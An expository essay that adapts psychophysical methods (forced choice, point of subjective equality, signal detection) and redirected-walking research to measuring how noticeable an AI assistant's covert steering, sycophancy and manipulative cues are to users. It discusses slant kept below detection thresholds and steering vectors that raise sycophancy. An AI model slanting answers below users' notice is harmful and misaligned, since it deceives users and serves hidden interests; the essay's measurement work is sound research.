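# Measuring how noticeable an AI assistant's covert steering is to users, with forced choice and the point of subjective equality

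## What a detection threshold is and what it could say about an AI assistant

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how the strength of a stimulus relates to what a person perceives. Its best-known quantity is the detection threshold, the strength at which people can just tell that a stimulus is there. Gustav Fechner laid out the basic methods in 1860, and researchers have since used them to study how people perceive faint lights, quiet tones and small weights. The same methods might measure how far an AI assistant can slant its answers before users notice.

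A shopper might ask an assistant to compare two pairs of headphones, A and B, that are about equally good. If the assistant described B slightly too favorably, calling its battery life "excellent" when the test results support "good", most shoppers would probably not notice. If it called A worthless and urged the shopper to buy B within the hour, nearly everyone would notice something wrong. Noticing must begin somewhere between those two answers, and a threshold would express that point as a number.

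Covert steering is slanting an assistant's answers toward a belief, a choice or a feeling without telling the user. The headphones are a commercial case. A political case would be an assistant that answers a question about rent control with four good arguments on one side and one weak argument on the other. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the facts warrant, as when someone shares a middling short story and the assistant says it is ready for a publisher. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from ordinary politeness by whether it makes the assistant less truthful. Some people do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who tested whether the system was merely agreeing with them by giving it deliberately flawed logic or putting the same question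 to a rival system.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that participants thought less of their choices after learning that a shopping agent had manipulated them in conversation, while participants who had used ordinary search did not. Experiments of this kind can measure what share of people noticed the steering, but a weaker or stronger slant would have produced a different share. Estimating a threshold therefore requires testing several strengths of slant. Each strength is assigned a number called the steering dose, s, which is zero for an answer with no slant.

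### The curve and the points on it

A psychometric function is the curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability of a given response. The observer is the person whose judgments are used to estimate the curve, in this case a reader of the assistant's answers. *The psychometric function* (2001) notes that stimulus strength is usually a physical quantity. A steering dose is not a physical quantity, which accounts for much of the difficulty of applying the method to text.

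The curve gives probabilities because people do not respond identically to the same stimulus every time. Their attention wanders, or a particular adjective catches their eye. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* explains that experimenters cannot observe a person's curve directly, so they infer it from many pairs of stimulus and response. The curve usually rises gradually, and the threshold is a point on that rise that researchers have agreed to use. The American philosopher Charles Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow argued from experiments with weights that even the smallest difference is sometimes detected. Jastrow also concluded that sensory traces too slight to reach consciousness could still influence judgment. The same may be true of slanted prose, so a dose below the threshold is hard to notice but not necessarily harmless.

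The horizontal axis of the graph shows the dose, from −10 (strongly slanted toward headphones A) through zero to +10 (strongly slanted toward B). The vertical axis shows the share of answers that one reader judges to favour B. For an invented reader, the curve is near 2 percent at a dose of −4, rises through 25 percent at zero, 50 percent at +2 and 75 percent at +4, and levels off near 98 percent at +8.

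The dose of +2 is this reader's point of subjective equality (PSE), the stimulus value at which the two directional answers are equally likely. An answer tilted two units toward B therefore sounds even-handed to this reader, who judges a truly even-handed answer, at dose zero, to favour A three times out of four. For sycophancy, the PSE would be the amount of excess praise that sounds like an honest opinion.

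The threshold range runs from the 25 percent point to the 75 percent point, here from zero to +4. Within it, the reader cannot reliably tell the direction of the slant. The steeper the curve, the narrower the range. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) explain in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* that the slope measures discrimination and the midpoint measures bias. A reader can discriminate well and still be biased, with a steep curve centred far from zero.

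Researchers report different parts of the curve. Liang and Acuna (2019), in *Artificial mental phenomena*, define the "just-noticeable difference" as the width, centred on the PSE, over which the response probability rises by 50 percentage points. This is the full threshold range, which is 4 units for the invented reader. *Short-Term Memory Affects Color Perception in Context* defines its threshold as the distance from the 50 to the 75 percent point, which would be 2 units on the same data. *Look at That Distractor* (2025), from virtual reality research on manipulating people's movement without their noticing, marks the lower threshold, the PSE and the upper threshold separately. A reader comparing thresholds across papers can be off by a factor of two because the definitions differ.

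### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

The shape of the curve, and what anyone can read off it, depends on the question the observer answers.

| Task | What the reader does | Range of the curve | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) | Sees an honest answer and a slanted one, and picks the slanted one | 50 to 100 percent correct | A detection threshold |
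| Signed comparison | Says which product an answer favours | 0 to 100 percent "favours B" | A PSE and a threshold range |
| Yes/no | Sees one answer and says whether it has a slant | From the false-alarm rate up toward 100 percent "yes" | Sensitivity mixed with willingness to report |

In strict 2AFC, a reader who notices nothing still has to choose and is right half the time by luck, so the curve starts at 50 percent. The usual threshold is 75 percent correct because that is midway between chance and perfection. Soranzo and Grassi (2014), in *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, trace this convention to earlier work. They add that some researchers prefer a higher point, but that researchers generally agree it shouldn't be lower. The 50 percent level marks guessing and belongs at dose zero whatever the reader's leanings, so it doesn't show what looks neutral to the reader, and a "PSE" from a strict 2AFC task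 has no useful meaning.

A signed comparison has no right answer at dose zero, and its curve runs from 0 to 100 percent. In a simple example from Storrs (2015), *Are high-level aftereffects perceptual?*, an observer sees computer-generated faces one at a time and classifies each as happy or sad, while the experimenter looks for the expression at which the answers switch. Many people also call this kind of task 2AFC because it permits two answers, which causes confusion. Liang and Acuna use the term this way. They asked a language system to assign a gender to an occupation such as electrician, varied the mixture of male and female cues in the question, and found the mixture at which the two answers were equally likely. That mixture is a valid PSE, but it comes from a task that presents one stimulus per trial.

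The wording of a signed comparison can bias the answers. The colour study asked observers which of two stimuli looked bluer, and the paper acknowledges that asking "which is yellower?" might have biased responses the other way even if the colours looked identical. Asking which headphones an answer favours also suggests that it favours one pair.

The yes/no task is the closest to ordinary use, since people outside a laboratory don't see the honest version of an answer next to the slanted one. It is also the hardest to interpret. A shopper may sense that the praise for B is excessive and still say "no" because they are reluctant to accuse the assistant without stronger evidence. Another may say "yes" to everything. Saying "yes" when there is no slant is a false alarm, and yes/no experiments need trials at dose zero to measure how often this happens. *Are you sure?*, on vision testing, notes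 that yes/no thresholds are generally higher than forced-choice ones because observers aren't made to guess. People shown very dim lights can sincerely report seeing nothing, yet pick the light's location correctly far more often than chance.

The drawback is that forced choice takes longer. Someone guessing between two alternatives is right half the time, so each trial provides little information. *Are you sure?* reports that a threshold typically takes 30 to 40 trials, about twice as many as yes/no testing needs. That takes minutes with flashes of light, but with an assistant's answers, 40 trials mean reading 80 passages, and readers judge differently when they are tired.

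### Sensitivity and criterion

A yes/no task mixes the reader's ability to tell slanted answers from honest ones with the reader's readiness to say "yes". Signal detection theory, which was developed for problems of this kind, separates the two. This account follows Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Suppose every answer leaves the reader with some amount of suspicion. The amount varies from answer to answer, clustering around a low average for honest answers and a higher average for slanted ones, and the two clusters overlap. The reader says "yes" whenever suspicion exceeds some level, called the criterion.

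Two proportions then describe the reader completely. The hit rate, H, is the share of slanted answers that get a "yes". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest answers that do. Write z(p) for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal distribution, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two clusters, in standard deviations. Zero means the reader cannot tell slanted answers from honest ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of the reader's cut-off from the neutral point midway between the clusters. It is positive when the reader is reluctant to report a slant and negative when the reader is quick to report one. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses this interpretation.

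In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the hit rate is 93.32 percent and the false-alarm rate is 30.85 percent. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.5, which indicates good sensitivity and a bias toward answering "yes". A reader with the same sensitivity but a c of +0.5 would flag only 69 percent of the slanted answers and 7 percent of the honest ones. The formulas don't work when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because the z value is then infinite. False-alarm rates of 0 will be common among cautious readers, who may never flag an honest answer. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each type.

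The same picture yields the score to expect in forced choice. May and Solomon (2013), in *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, model the observer as someone who gets a noisy internal signal from each of the two stimuli and picks the larger. If both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by d′, then the difference between them has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the two sources of noise add. The choice is correct whenever that difference is above zero, so

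proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ, the reverse of z, turns standard deviations back into a proportion. A d′ of zero gives 50 percent, and a d′ of 2 gives 92 percent. The usual threshold of 75 percent correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. Some laboratories set the bar elsewhere: *Temporal information loss in the macaque early visual system* used 82 percent correct, or a d′ of about 1.27.

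A reader with a d′ of 0.95 and a neutral criterion, seeing one answer at a time, would flag 68 percent of slanted answers and 32 percent of honest ones. Steering can therefore be above the forced-choice threshold without users reliably detecting it in practice.

### What the method assumes

All of this assumes that a larger dose is a stronger stimulus. That is a safe assumption for tones, but it can fail even in vision. Small differences between the images in the two eyes produce a sense of depth, but very large ones do not, so performance rises and then falls as the difference grows. Slanted text could behave the same way if, for example, praise for a short story becomes so lavish that the reader takes it for a joke.

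The method also assumes that the observer's behavior doesn't change between the first trial and the last. *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts* (Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg, 2015) names habituation and changing decision factors as reasons this assumption can fail. Failure seems especially likely with readers of an assistant's answers, since asking them about slant gives them a reason to start looking for it. Simulations in *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior* (Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann, 2011) showed that such violations can make confidence intervals too narrow however many trials are collected, although a simple adjustment largely corrects the error.

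Each trial should be independent of the ones before it, but forced choice ensures this less well than its reputation suggests. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* points out that an observer who has just answered "second" may tend to answer "first", and that the standard bias measures miss this because they average over all trials, where opposite tendencies cancel. The formulas for d′ also assume that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for honest and slanted answers. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful. This assumption can be tested with graded confidence ratings but not with yes/no data.

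The most important assumption behind the PSE is that the observer's answers reflect what they perceived. Morgan and colleagues describe an experiment in which observers judged whether the middle of three blobs sat above or below the line through the other two. When observers followed the rule "answer 'up' if unsure", the midpoint of the curve moved but its slope did not change. The invented reader's PSE of +2 could have a similar cause. Mild enthusiasm for B may sound neutral to that reader, or the reader may say "A" whenever unsure. A signed comparison of single answers would give the same curve in both cases.

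## How virtual reality research measured unnoticed manipulation

Virtual reality researchers encountered this ambiguity when they tried to measure how far they could alter people's movements without the people noticing. Their estimate of what felt normal shifted when they reworded the question.

A person wearing a headset can walk through a virtual city only as far as the walls of the real room allow. Redirected walking, a technique that dates from 2001, extends this range by making the virtual scene move slightly differently from the walker's body. If the scene rotates a little while someone walks down a virtual street, the walker corrects course without thinking and follows a curve across the real floor. This is possible because people tend to rely on vision when it conflicts with signals from the muscles and the inner ear. In early studies, researchers asked people after a walk whether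 they had noticed a manipulation. The answers suggested that redirection could go unnoticed, but did not show how much. Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues measured this in *Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques* (2010), and later experimenters have used their figures for comparison.

### Turning on the spot

The strength of a manipulation in this field is its gain:

gain = virtual movement / physical movement

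At a gain of 1, the scene moves exactly as the body does. For the scene to turn 90 degrees, a person has to turn 180 degrees at a rotation gain of 0.5, but only 60 degrees at a gain of 1.5.

Fourteen people, including two of the authors, took part in the rotation experiment. Each wore a headset in a darkened laboratory and saw a model of the German city of Münster. A written instruction told them to turn left or right until a red dot was straight ahead. The virtual turn was always 90 degrees, while the physical turn varied. Participants then answered the question "Was the virtual movement smaller or greater than the physical movement?" by pressing one of two buttons, with no option for "I can't tell".

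Steinicke and colleagues used the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter fixes a set of strengths in advance and presents each one many times in random order. They chose 11 gains, from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, and ran ten trials at each, or 110 turns per person. The random order keeps participants from predicting the next gain from the last one. The method is slow because many trials use gains at which the answer is fairly obvious. A session took three hours, including two further experiments on distance and curvature.

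The paper calls this a 2AFC task, but it is a signed comparison, since the participant never has to tell a manipulated turn from an unmanipulated one. Grechkin, Thomas and colleagues made this objection in *Revisiting Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking* (2016) and proposed the name "pseudo-2AFC". They also noted that both permitted answers imply some manipulation, which may make participants look harder for it. They didn't recommend a strict 2AFC task for curved walking because it would require two walks per trial, doubling the physical effort.

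### From answers to thresholds

Steinicke and colleagues dropped two people who had mixed up the buttons or misunderstood the task. They pooled the answers of the other twelve, a step that can itself flatten a curve, and fitted a logistic function, an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

share answering "smaller" = 1 / (1 + e^(a × gain + b))

The share is 50 percent when the exponent is zero, which happens at a gain of −b/a, the PSE. The share is 75 percent when the exponential term equals 1/3 and 25 percent when it equals 3, so the two thresholds lie ln 3 / a, or about 1.1/a, on either side of the PSE. The experiment gave a PSE of 0.96 and thresholds of 0.67 and 1.24, so a is about 3.9 and b is about −3.7.

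To make a 90-degree virtual turn, a user physically turns 90 degrees divided by the gain. At a gain of 0.67, that is 134 degrees, or 49 percent more than the virtual turn. At 1.24, it is 73 degrees, or about 20 percent less. At the PSE of 0.96, it is about 94 degrees, so the physical and virtual turns that felt equal differed by only about 4 degrees.

Much of the asymmetry in "49 percent more or 20 percent less" comes from dividing 1 by each threshold to get the percentages. A logistic curve is symmetric, so its thresholds are equally far from the PSE. If the PSE had been exactly 1 and the curve just as steep, the thresholds would have been 0.715 and 1.285, which convert to 40 percent more and 22 percent less. Steinicke and colleagues concluded that people are less likely to notice a scene that turns too little than one that turns too much. Some of the asymmetry may be real, because earlier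 experiments on head movements had found one in the same direction.

At the thresholds, people still chose the right direction three times out of four, so the thresholds don't mark the limit of what people can detect. The paper's summary nevertheless describes turns up to the thresholds as unnoticed. Beyond them, accuracy rises slowly. At a gain of 0.5, where people turned 180 degrees while the scene turned 90 degrees, the fitted curve still implies that about 15 percent of answers were wrong.

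In the distance experiment, people walked until they had covered five virtual metres, then judged whether the virtual distance was smaller or larger than the physical one. The PSE was a gain of 1.07 and the thresholds were 0.86 and 1.26, so physical walks of about 4.0 to 5.8 metres were hard to distinguish from five virtual metres. Steinicke and colleagues printed 4.3 to 6.3 metres because they multiplied by the gain instead of dividing. In the curvature experiment, people followed a straight virtual pavement while the rotating scene bent their real path, then said whether they had curved left or right. They were right 75 percent of the time when the real path had a radius of about 22 metres, which is a bend of 13 degrees over five metres. A full circle of that radius needs a hall more than 40 metres across, but the laboratory measured 10 by 7 metres.

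### "Greater or not" and "smaller or greater"

The same group had reported a very similar rotation experiment two years earlier in *Analyses of Human Sensitivity to Redirected Walking* (Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues, 2008). It used the same 11 gains, ten trials at each and 12 participants, but asked whether or not the physical rotation was greater than the virtual one. The PSE was 0.84 and the thresholds were 0.59 and 1.10. On these figures, designers could turn people 68 percent more or 10 percent less than the scene showed.

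The suspected cause was the phrase "or not". A person who feels no difference between the two movements can truthfully answer "not greater", so everyone who is unsure answers "not". For half the answers to be "greater", the physical turn then has to be clearly greater, which pushes the PSE toward lower gains. With "smaller or greater", neither answer is truthful for someone who feels no difference.

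The results fit this explanation well. The PSE moved by 0.12 between the two experiments, but the distance between the thresholds hardly changed, at 0.51 in 2008 and 0.57 in 2010. A rule for answering when unsure should have this effect, as it did in the experiment with the three blobs. The evidence is still only suggestive, because the two experiments used different samples of about a dozen people each, and the 2010 paper gives the small samples as another possible cause of the difference. The new wording also does not rule out bias altogether.

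A change of wording moved the upper limit on physical turning from 68 percent to 49 percent and the lower limit from 10 percent to 20 percent, with little sign that anyone's perception had changed. A study that asked readers whether an answer was "biased or not" would risk the same problem.

In another experiment in the 2008 paper, participants made two turns in a row, one with a gain of 1 and the other with a gain that varied from trial to trial, and judged which physical turn was greater. The PSE was 0.99, with thresholds of 0.76 and 1.19. Any distortion the headset introduces affects both turns equally and cancels out, so a PSE this close to 1 doesn't show that an unaltered scene feels natural. Showing readers an honest answer next to a slanted one would similarly cancel out their own leanings.

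### Different headsets and different people

The headset used in 2010 showed a view only 40 degrees wide. Williams and Peck (2019), in *Estimation of Rotation Gain Thresholds Considering FOV, Gender, and Distractors*, repeated the rotation experiment with a modern headset. They masked the display to 40 degrees in one block of trials and left it at its full 110 degrees in the other. Eight women and eight men completed the study. With the narrow view, the pooled thresholds came within 0.03 of the 2010 values, although a statistical comparison of individual PSEs was inconclusive. With the wide view, the threshold range grew by almost half. Williams and Peck suggest that the extra visual information made it harder for people to consider what their bodies felt.

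| Rotation experiment | Lower threshold | PSE | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinicke and colleagues, 2008, "greater or not" | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Steinicke and colleagues, 2008, two turns in a row | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| Steinicke and colleagues, 2010, "smaller or greater" | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Williams and Peck, 40-degree view | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| Williams and Peck, 110-degree view | 0.67 | 1.06 | 1.44 |
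| The same, women only | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| The same, men only | 0.70 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

The difference between women and men appeared only with the wide view. Williams and Peck recommend separate settings for women and men, but eight people per group seems too few to support that. They also cite a study of curved walking that found the opposite difference, with women less sensitive than men. Lighting seems to matter less. *Sensitivity to Redirected Walking Considering Gaze, Posture, and Luminance* (2025) compared bright and dim displays and found no effect on rotation judgments.

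Differences between individuals were larger than any of these. Individual PSEs ranged from 0.83 to 1.34 in the 2010 rotation experiment, and from 0.47 to 1.38 in Williams and Peck's wide-view trials. A gain that one person experiences as an exact match can seem plainly wrong to another. Some of the spread is probably noise from fitting curves to few trials. For example, in trials where a virtual deer ran past, one participant's fitted PSE was −0.65, which would mean a scene turning the wrong way, even though the lowest gain in the experiment was 0.6.

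Hutton, Ziccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Individualized Calibration of Rotation Gain Thresholds for Redirected Walking*, tried to measure each user's threshold in about five minutes. They tested two procedures that choose each rotation gain from the user's previous answers. A staircase, which moves up or down by 0.1 at a time, gave an average upper threshold of 1.92. A procedure called PEST, which can jump from high to low gains, gave 1.56 for the same 20 people. The participants then walked a short path with a turn in it while these gains were applied. They failed to notice the staircase's upper threshold 30 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for PEST. An average threshold from earlier research did about as well as PEST, at 80 percent, so personal calibration had no clear benefit in this test.

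### Small steps and long exposure

A likely reason for the staircase's high figure is that people got used to the manipulation as it grew. Grechkin and colleagues found something similar with curved paths, where a smaller radius means a tighter curve and a stronger manipulation. In their first experiment, they used a fixed set of curvatures and asked whether the path had curved left or right. The threshold was a radius of 11.6 metres. In their second, they asked other people whether the path had curved, and used an adaptive procedure to choose the curvatures. The threshold fell to 6.4 metres. When they allowed even tighter curves for the last six participants, it fell to about 5 metres.

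Grechkin and colleagues suspect that the procedure raised the curvature in steps too small to notice. The two experiments also differed in their question and participants, so nobody can say how much the steps contributed. The second experiment had no check on false alarms, because its procedure assumed that people never report a curve on a straight path.

Bölling, Stein and colleagues tested adaptation directly in *Shrinking Circles* (2019). Twelve people first judged whether their path had curved left or right at a range of curvatures. The next day they walked back and forth 150 times, for about 20 minutes, while the scene always bent their path to the right with a radius of 9.6 metres. Then they repeated the judgments. Two people had apparently swapped the "left" and "right" answers, leaving ten for the analysis.

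Before the exposure, the path that felt straight was nearly straight, with a radius of 97 metres. Afterward, it curved to the right with a radius of 12 metres. The threshold for noticing a rightward bend fell from 7.7 to 5.4 metres, so people now missed bends they had detected the day before. The threshold for leftward bends rose from 11 to 22 metres, so people could notice gentler ones. The slope of the psychometric curve did not change significantly, and by the next day its midpoint had returned almost to straight ahead.

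If readers adapted to a slanted assistant in the same way, its slant would start to sound neutral and an even-handed answer would seem to lean the other way. Experiments on walking cannot show that this happens with text, but researchers could use the same design to test it by measuring the curve, exposing people to a constant slant, and measuring the curve again.

However, the second measurement may disturb the adaptation it is meant to measure. Hypki, Anvari and colleagues, in *Long-term Adaptation in VR* (2026), gave ten people nine sessions of 200 curved walks over two weeks. When they tried to walk straight without visual guidance on later days, they drifted about a metre to the right, even after a weekend away. Their detection thresholds, measured a day or so after the previous exposure, had not shifted. Twice, the threshold test came just before the straight-walking test, and both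 times the drift was less than half as large as in the preceding session. Hypki and colleagues suspect that the threshold test undid the adaptation by exposing people to many different curvatures, including leftward ones.

### Looking for it, missing it and putting up with it

Participants in these experiments knew that the scene might be altered, and their only task was to detect the change. Steinicke and colleagues therefore called their 2010 thresholds conservative and expected that people occupied with another task would miss much larger gains. The University of Hamburg's project summary, *Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking*, likewise describes people as quite good at detecting manipulation when they concentrate on it and have no other task.

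Experiments with distractions give uneven support for this. In *Look at That Distractor*, a distracting object widened the range for walking distance from 0.91–1.15 to 0.84–1.32. In Williams and Peck's experiment, a running deer had a clear effect only on women with the wide field of view, whose lower threshold dropped from 0.65 to 0.37. The exact value of 0.37 is unreliable because it is well below any gain they tested. People who use an assistant are normally busy with their own question, so a threshold measured with readers who are looking for slant would probably overstate how much ordinary users notice.

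Other researchers doubted that detection was the right limit. *Rethinking Redirected Walking* (Rietzler, Gugenheimer and colleagues, 2018) asked people how natural their walking felt and whether they would accept the manipulation as a way of getting around. It measured curvature in degrees of turning per metre walked. The 2010 circle, with its 22-metre radius, equals 2.6 degrees per metre, and participants in the 2018 study detected the manipulation at 5.2. Doubling that made walking feel no less natural and caused no more sickness. People accepted up to 20 degrees per metre, which is enough curvature for someone to walk "straight" indefinitely in a room six metres square.

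Acceptance differs from detection, and it depends on what the manipulation is for. Redirection keeps walkers from hitting a wall, so they have little reason to object when they find out. A shopper who notices that an assistant favors headphones B may also keep using it, but the slant could serve the seller at the shopper's expense. An experiment on assistants would have to measure noticing and acceptance separately, because high tolerance for one kind of steering is little evidence of whether people can notice it.

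### What made the measurement possible, and what text has

Redirected walking is measured on a physical scale. A gain is a ratio of two angles or two distances, so any laboratory can reproduce a gain of 1.24 and compare its results with those from Münster. When estimates disagreed, researchers knew the stimulus was the same, so they could look for the cause in the headset, the question or the participants. An assistant's text has no such scale. A dose of 4 from one way of slanting answers may not match a dose of 4 from another, and building a usable substitute is a separate problem.

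Gain also has a true zero. A gain of 1 means no manipulation, whatever anyone perceives, so a PSE of 0.96 or 0.84 can count as an error of known size. Text has a true zero only in some cases. An experimenter can leave out the instruction to slant an answer, but the assistant may still favor one side by default. People can agree on what an unslanted answer would contain when two pairs of headphones have equal test results, or when a user insists on a wrong sum. They may not agree about rent control, and a PSE would then describe the reader's position relative to one assistant's habits.

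The question researchers asked walkers had a correct answer on every trial except those at a gain of 1. Researchers could therefore define a threshold as 75 percent correct and identify people who had swapped the buttons, because their response curves were reversed. Questions about text can also have a correct answer if the experimenters slant the text themselves and record what they did. They can then ask "Which of these two answers did we slant?", which has a correct answer even if nobody can agree on what perfect balance is, whereas "Was the assistant biased?" usually has none when asked about an ordinary conversation.

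Walkers also had the advantage of independent evidence from their muscles and inner ears about the physical turn on every trial, and their task was to compare that evidence with what they saw. A reader who knows nothing about headphones has no second source to compare with the assistant's description, and so could miss even a large slant. A threshold for text will therefore probably depend heavily on what the reader already knows.

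## Making answers that are slanted by known amounts

Slant in an assistant's answers has no physical scale like gain, so experimenters have to measure it by recording what they did to produce each answer or by counting something in the finished text.

| Scale | What the number records | What zero slant means |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | How hard the experimenter pushes the model's internal activity in one direction while it writes | The model's ordinary behavior |
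| Graded prompts | Which instruction the model received, such as "slightly favor B" or "strongly favor B" | No instruction to favor anything |
| Cue rate | The share of answers with at least one manipulative device from a fixed list | No device from that list |
| Promoted share | The share of recommended items that a seller paid to promote | The share an assistant would reach by ignoring who paid |
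| Numerical shift | How far an estimate moves from the model's usual one | The usual estimate, right or wrong |
| Selection | How far the chosen evidence departs from the available evidence | The same proportions as in the full pool |

The experimenter chooses a steering vector or a graded prompt before the text is generated, and neither guarantees how slanted the text will be. The other four scales describe the text itself, but each covers only one way of slanting it.

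### Steering vectors

A language model converts the words it has read into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at each of its layers before producing the next word. Texts that express disgust shift the activations in a fairly consistent direction. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, computed such directions for six emotions from about 54,000 labeled Reddit comments. For each emotion, they averaged the activations for comments that expressed it and subtracted the average for the other categories. The result is a steering vector, which they added to the activations at every layer while the model wrote:

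steered activation = original activation + s × steering vector

They had a small open model write texts for 19 prompts, such as a description of a family's typical day in the 1980s, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 people read all the texts for one prompt and rated, on scales from 0 to 7, how strongly each text conveyed each of the six emotions and how comprehensible it was.

| s | Perceived disgust | Comprehensibility of the same texts | Perceived joy, in texts steered toward joy |
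|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 2.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 5.86 | 3.46 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 5.87 | 3.57 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 3.81 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 4.11 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.28 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 4.63 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 3.83 |

Fear rose about as much as disgust. Surprise hardly changed, going from 1.47 to 1.18, so the same range of settings can shift one emotion a lot and another very little.

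Diallo and colleagues recommend steering strengths around 0.15, where the text still reads well. Only 30 percent of the total rise in disgust happens by that point, and the rest comes as the text gets harder to understand. Suppose a reader sees an unsteered text next to one steered toward disgust and has to say which one the experimenter altered. The reader could ignore disgust and pick whichever text makes less sense. If we treat the comprehensibility ratings as the noisy signal in the forced-choice model, a reader who did this would be right about 85 percent of the time at a strength of 0.35, 80 percent at 0.30, and 63 percent at 0.20, but barely more often than chance at 0.15.

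These figures are rough, because the spread of the ratings includes differences between raters and between prompts. Still, a researcher who fitted a curve to such answers would find a 75 percent threshold between 0.25 and 0.30, even if nobody had noticed any disgust. The surprise texts can be used to check for this problem, because their quality was among the fastest to fall but they didn't seem more surprising. Readers who can pick them out must be responding to something else, most likely the damage to the text.

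Steering also changed the content of the example texts, although Diallo and colleagues describe style as a filter that leaves the facts alone. In the unsteered text, the 1980s family eats spaghetti and watches television together, while in the version steered toward anger, they can't afford a washing machine and the children wear the same clothes every day. If a steered product review changed in this way, readers might notice the altered facts rather than the tone.

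### A vector tested on people before use

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) checked for loss of quality before their main trials. They steered a much larger model toward "relationship-seeking" behavior, which includes warmth, humor, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience. They trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, instead of averaging activations. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely. They trained 32 vectors and kept the one that best combined a strong effect with little loss of coherence.

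This vector works in both directions, so its strength can be negative or positive, as a signed comparison requires. In a calibration study, 297 British adults saw replies generated at strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. For the rating tasks, they read three conversations, one at a negative strength, one at zero and one at a positive strength, and then held a live conversation. They rated each conversation on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and separately for coherence. For the ranking tasks, they ranked five sets of four replies, each set answering the same prompt, from most to least relationship-seeking. They then chatted with four versions of the model at once and ranked those too.

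Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with s, so equal steps in s looked roughly equal to readers, which was not true of the disgust vector. Coherence showed no significant linear decline, but a straight line through the ratings would also be flat if coherence fell at both ends of the scale. On standard capability tests, the model's performance did drop more at ±1.5, and Kirk and colleagues kept their main trials between −1 and +1.

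In the four-week trial of 2,028 people, participants found the model most engaging at +0.5 and less so at +1. People can therefore perceive a steadily increasing dose and still prefer a moderate one. If an experimenter asked readers which reply they preferred, the resulting curve would rise and then fall, and a threshold computed from it would mean little. Moderate doses may also be harder to notice than their size suggests, since people who enjoy a reply have less reason to examine it.

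Graded prompts are simpler, and they work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't access. Kirk and colleagues compared them with the vector on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, scored by another model. One unit of s raised the score by 2.39 points, while an equivalent step in the prompt raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Some of the difference may come from the models themselves, because the steered model was Llama. The vector's clearer advantage was that users couldn't undo it. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the scores of prompted models shifted by about four points, compared with less than 0.25 for the strongly steered model. Resistance to such requests matters for live chats but not for answers written in advance, where graded prompts may be good enough if someone measures the resulting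 slant.

Values of s aren't comparable across vectors. The disgust texts were becoming incoherent at s = 0.35, while Kirk and colleagues' model stayed largely coherent at s = 1. Nor is s = 0 a universal neutral point. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median model from 2025 was as relationship-seeking as their steered model at s = 0.28. A reader used to recent assistants may find the unsteered model slightly cold, and habit alone could put that reader's PSE near 0.28.

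A vector can also change traits other than the one it is named for. As the relationship-seeking strength increased from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 to 89 percent. A reader who noticed the steering might be reacting to the extra agreement instead of the warmth.

### Counting what is in the text

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues when it discussed public policy with people in Britain, the United States and India. The eight cues included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency and maligning an out-group. When the researchers instructed the model to use such cues, 30.3 percent of its answers contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8 percent did.

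In that second case, more than 90 percent of the answers contained no listed cue, although the model argued for one side throughout. Answers can therefore be strongly slanted even when the cue rate is zero. The rate also describes a batch of answers rather than a single one, and it counts an answer with one mild cue the same as an answer with five blatant ones. More cues don't necessarily mean more influence, either. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, while maligning an out-group was associated with more movement.

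The comparison group in this experiment read information cards instead of talking to the model, and the cards also favored one side. This comparison suited a study of whether conversation persuades people more than static text does. A threshold experiment would also need a group that gets answers with no added slant.

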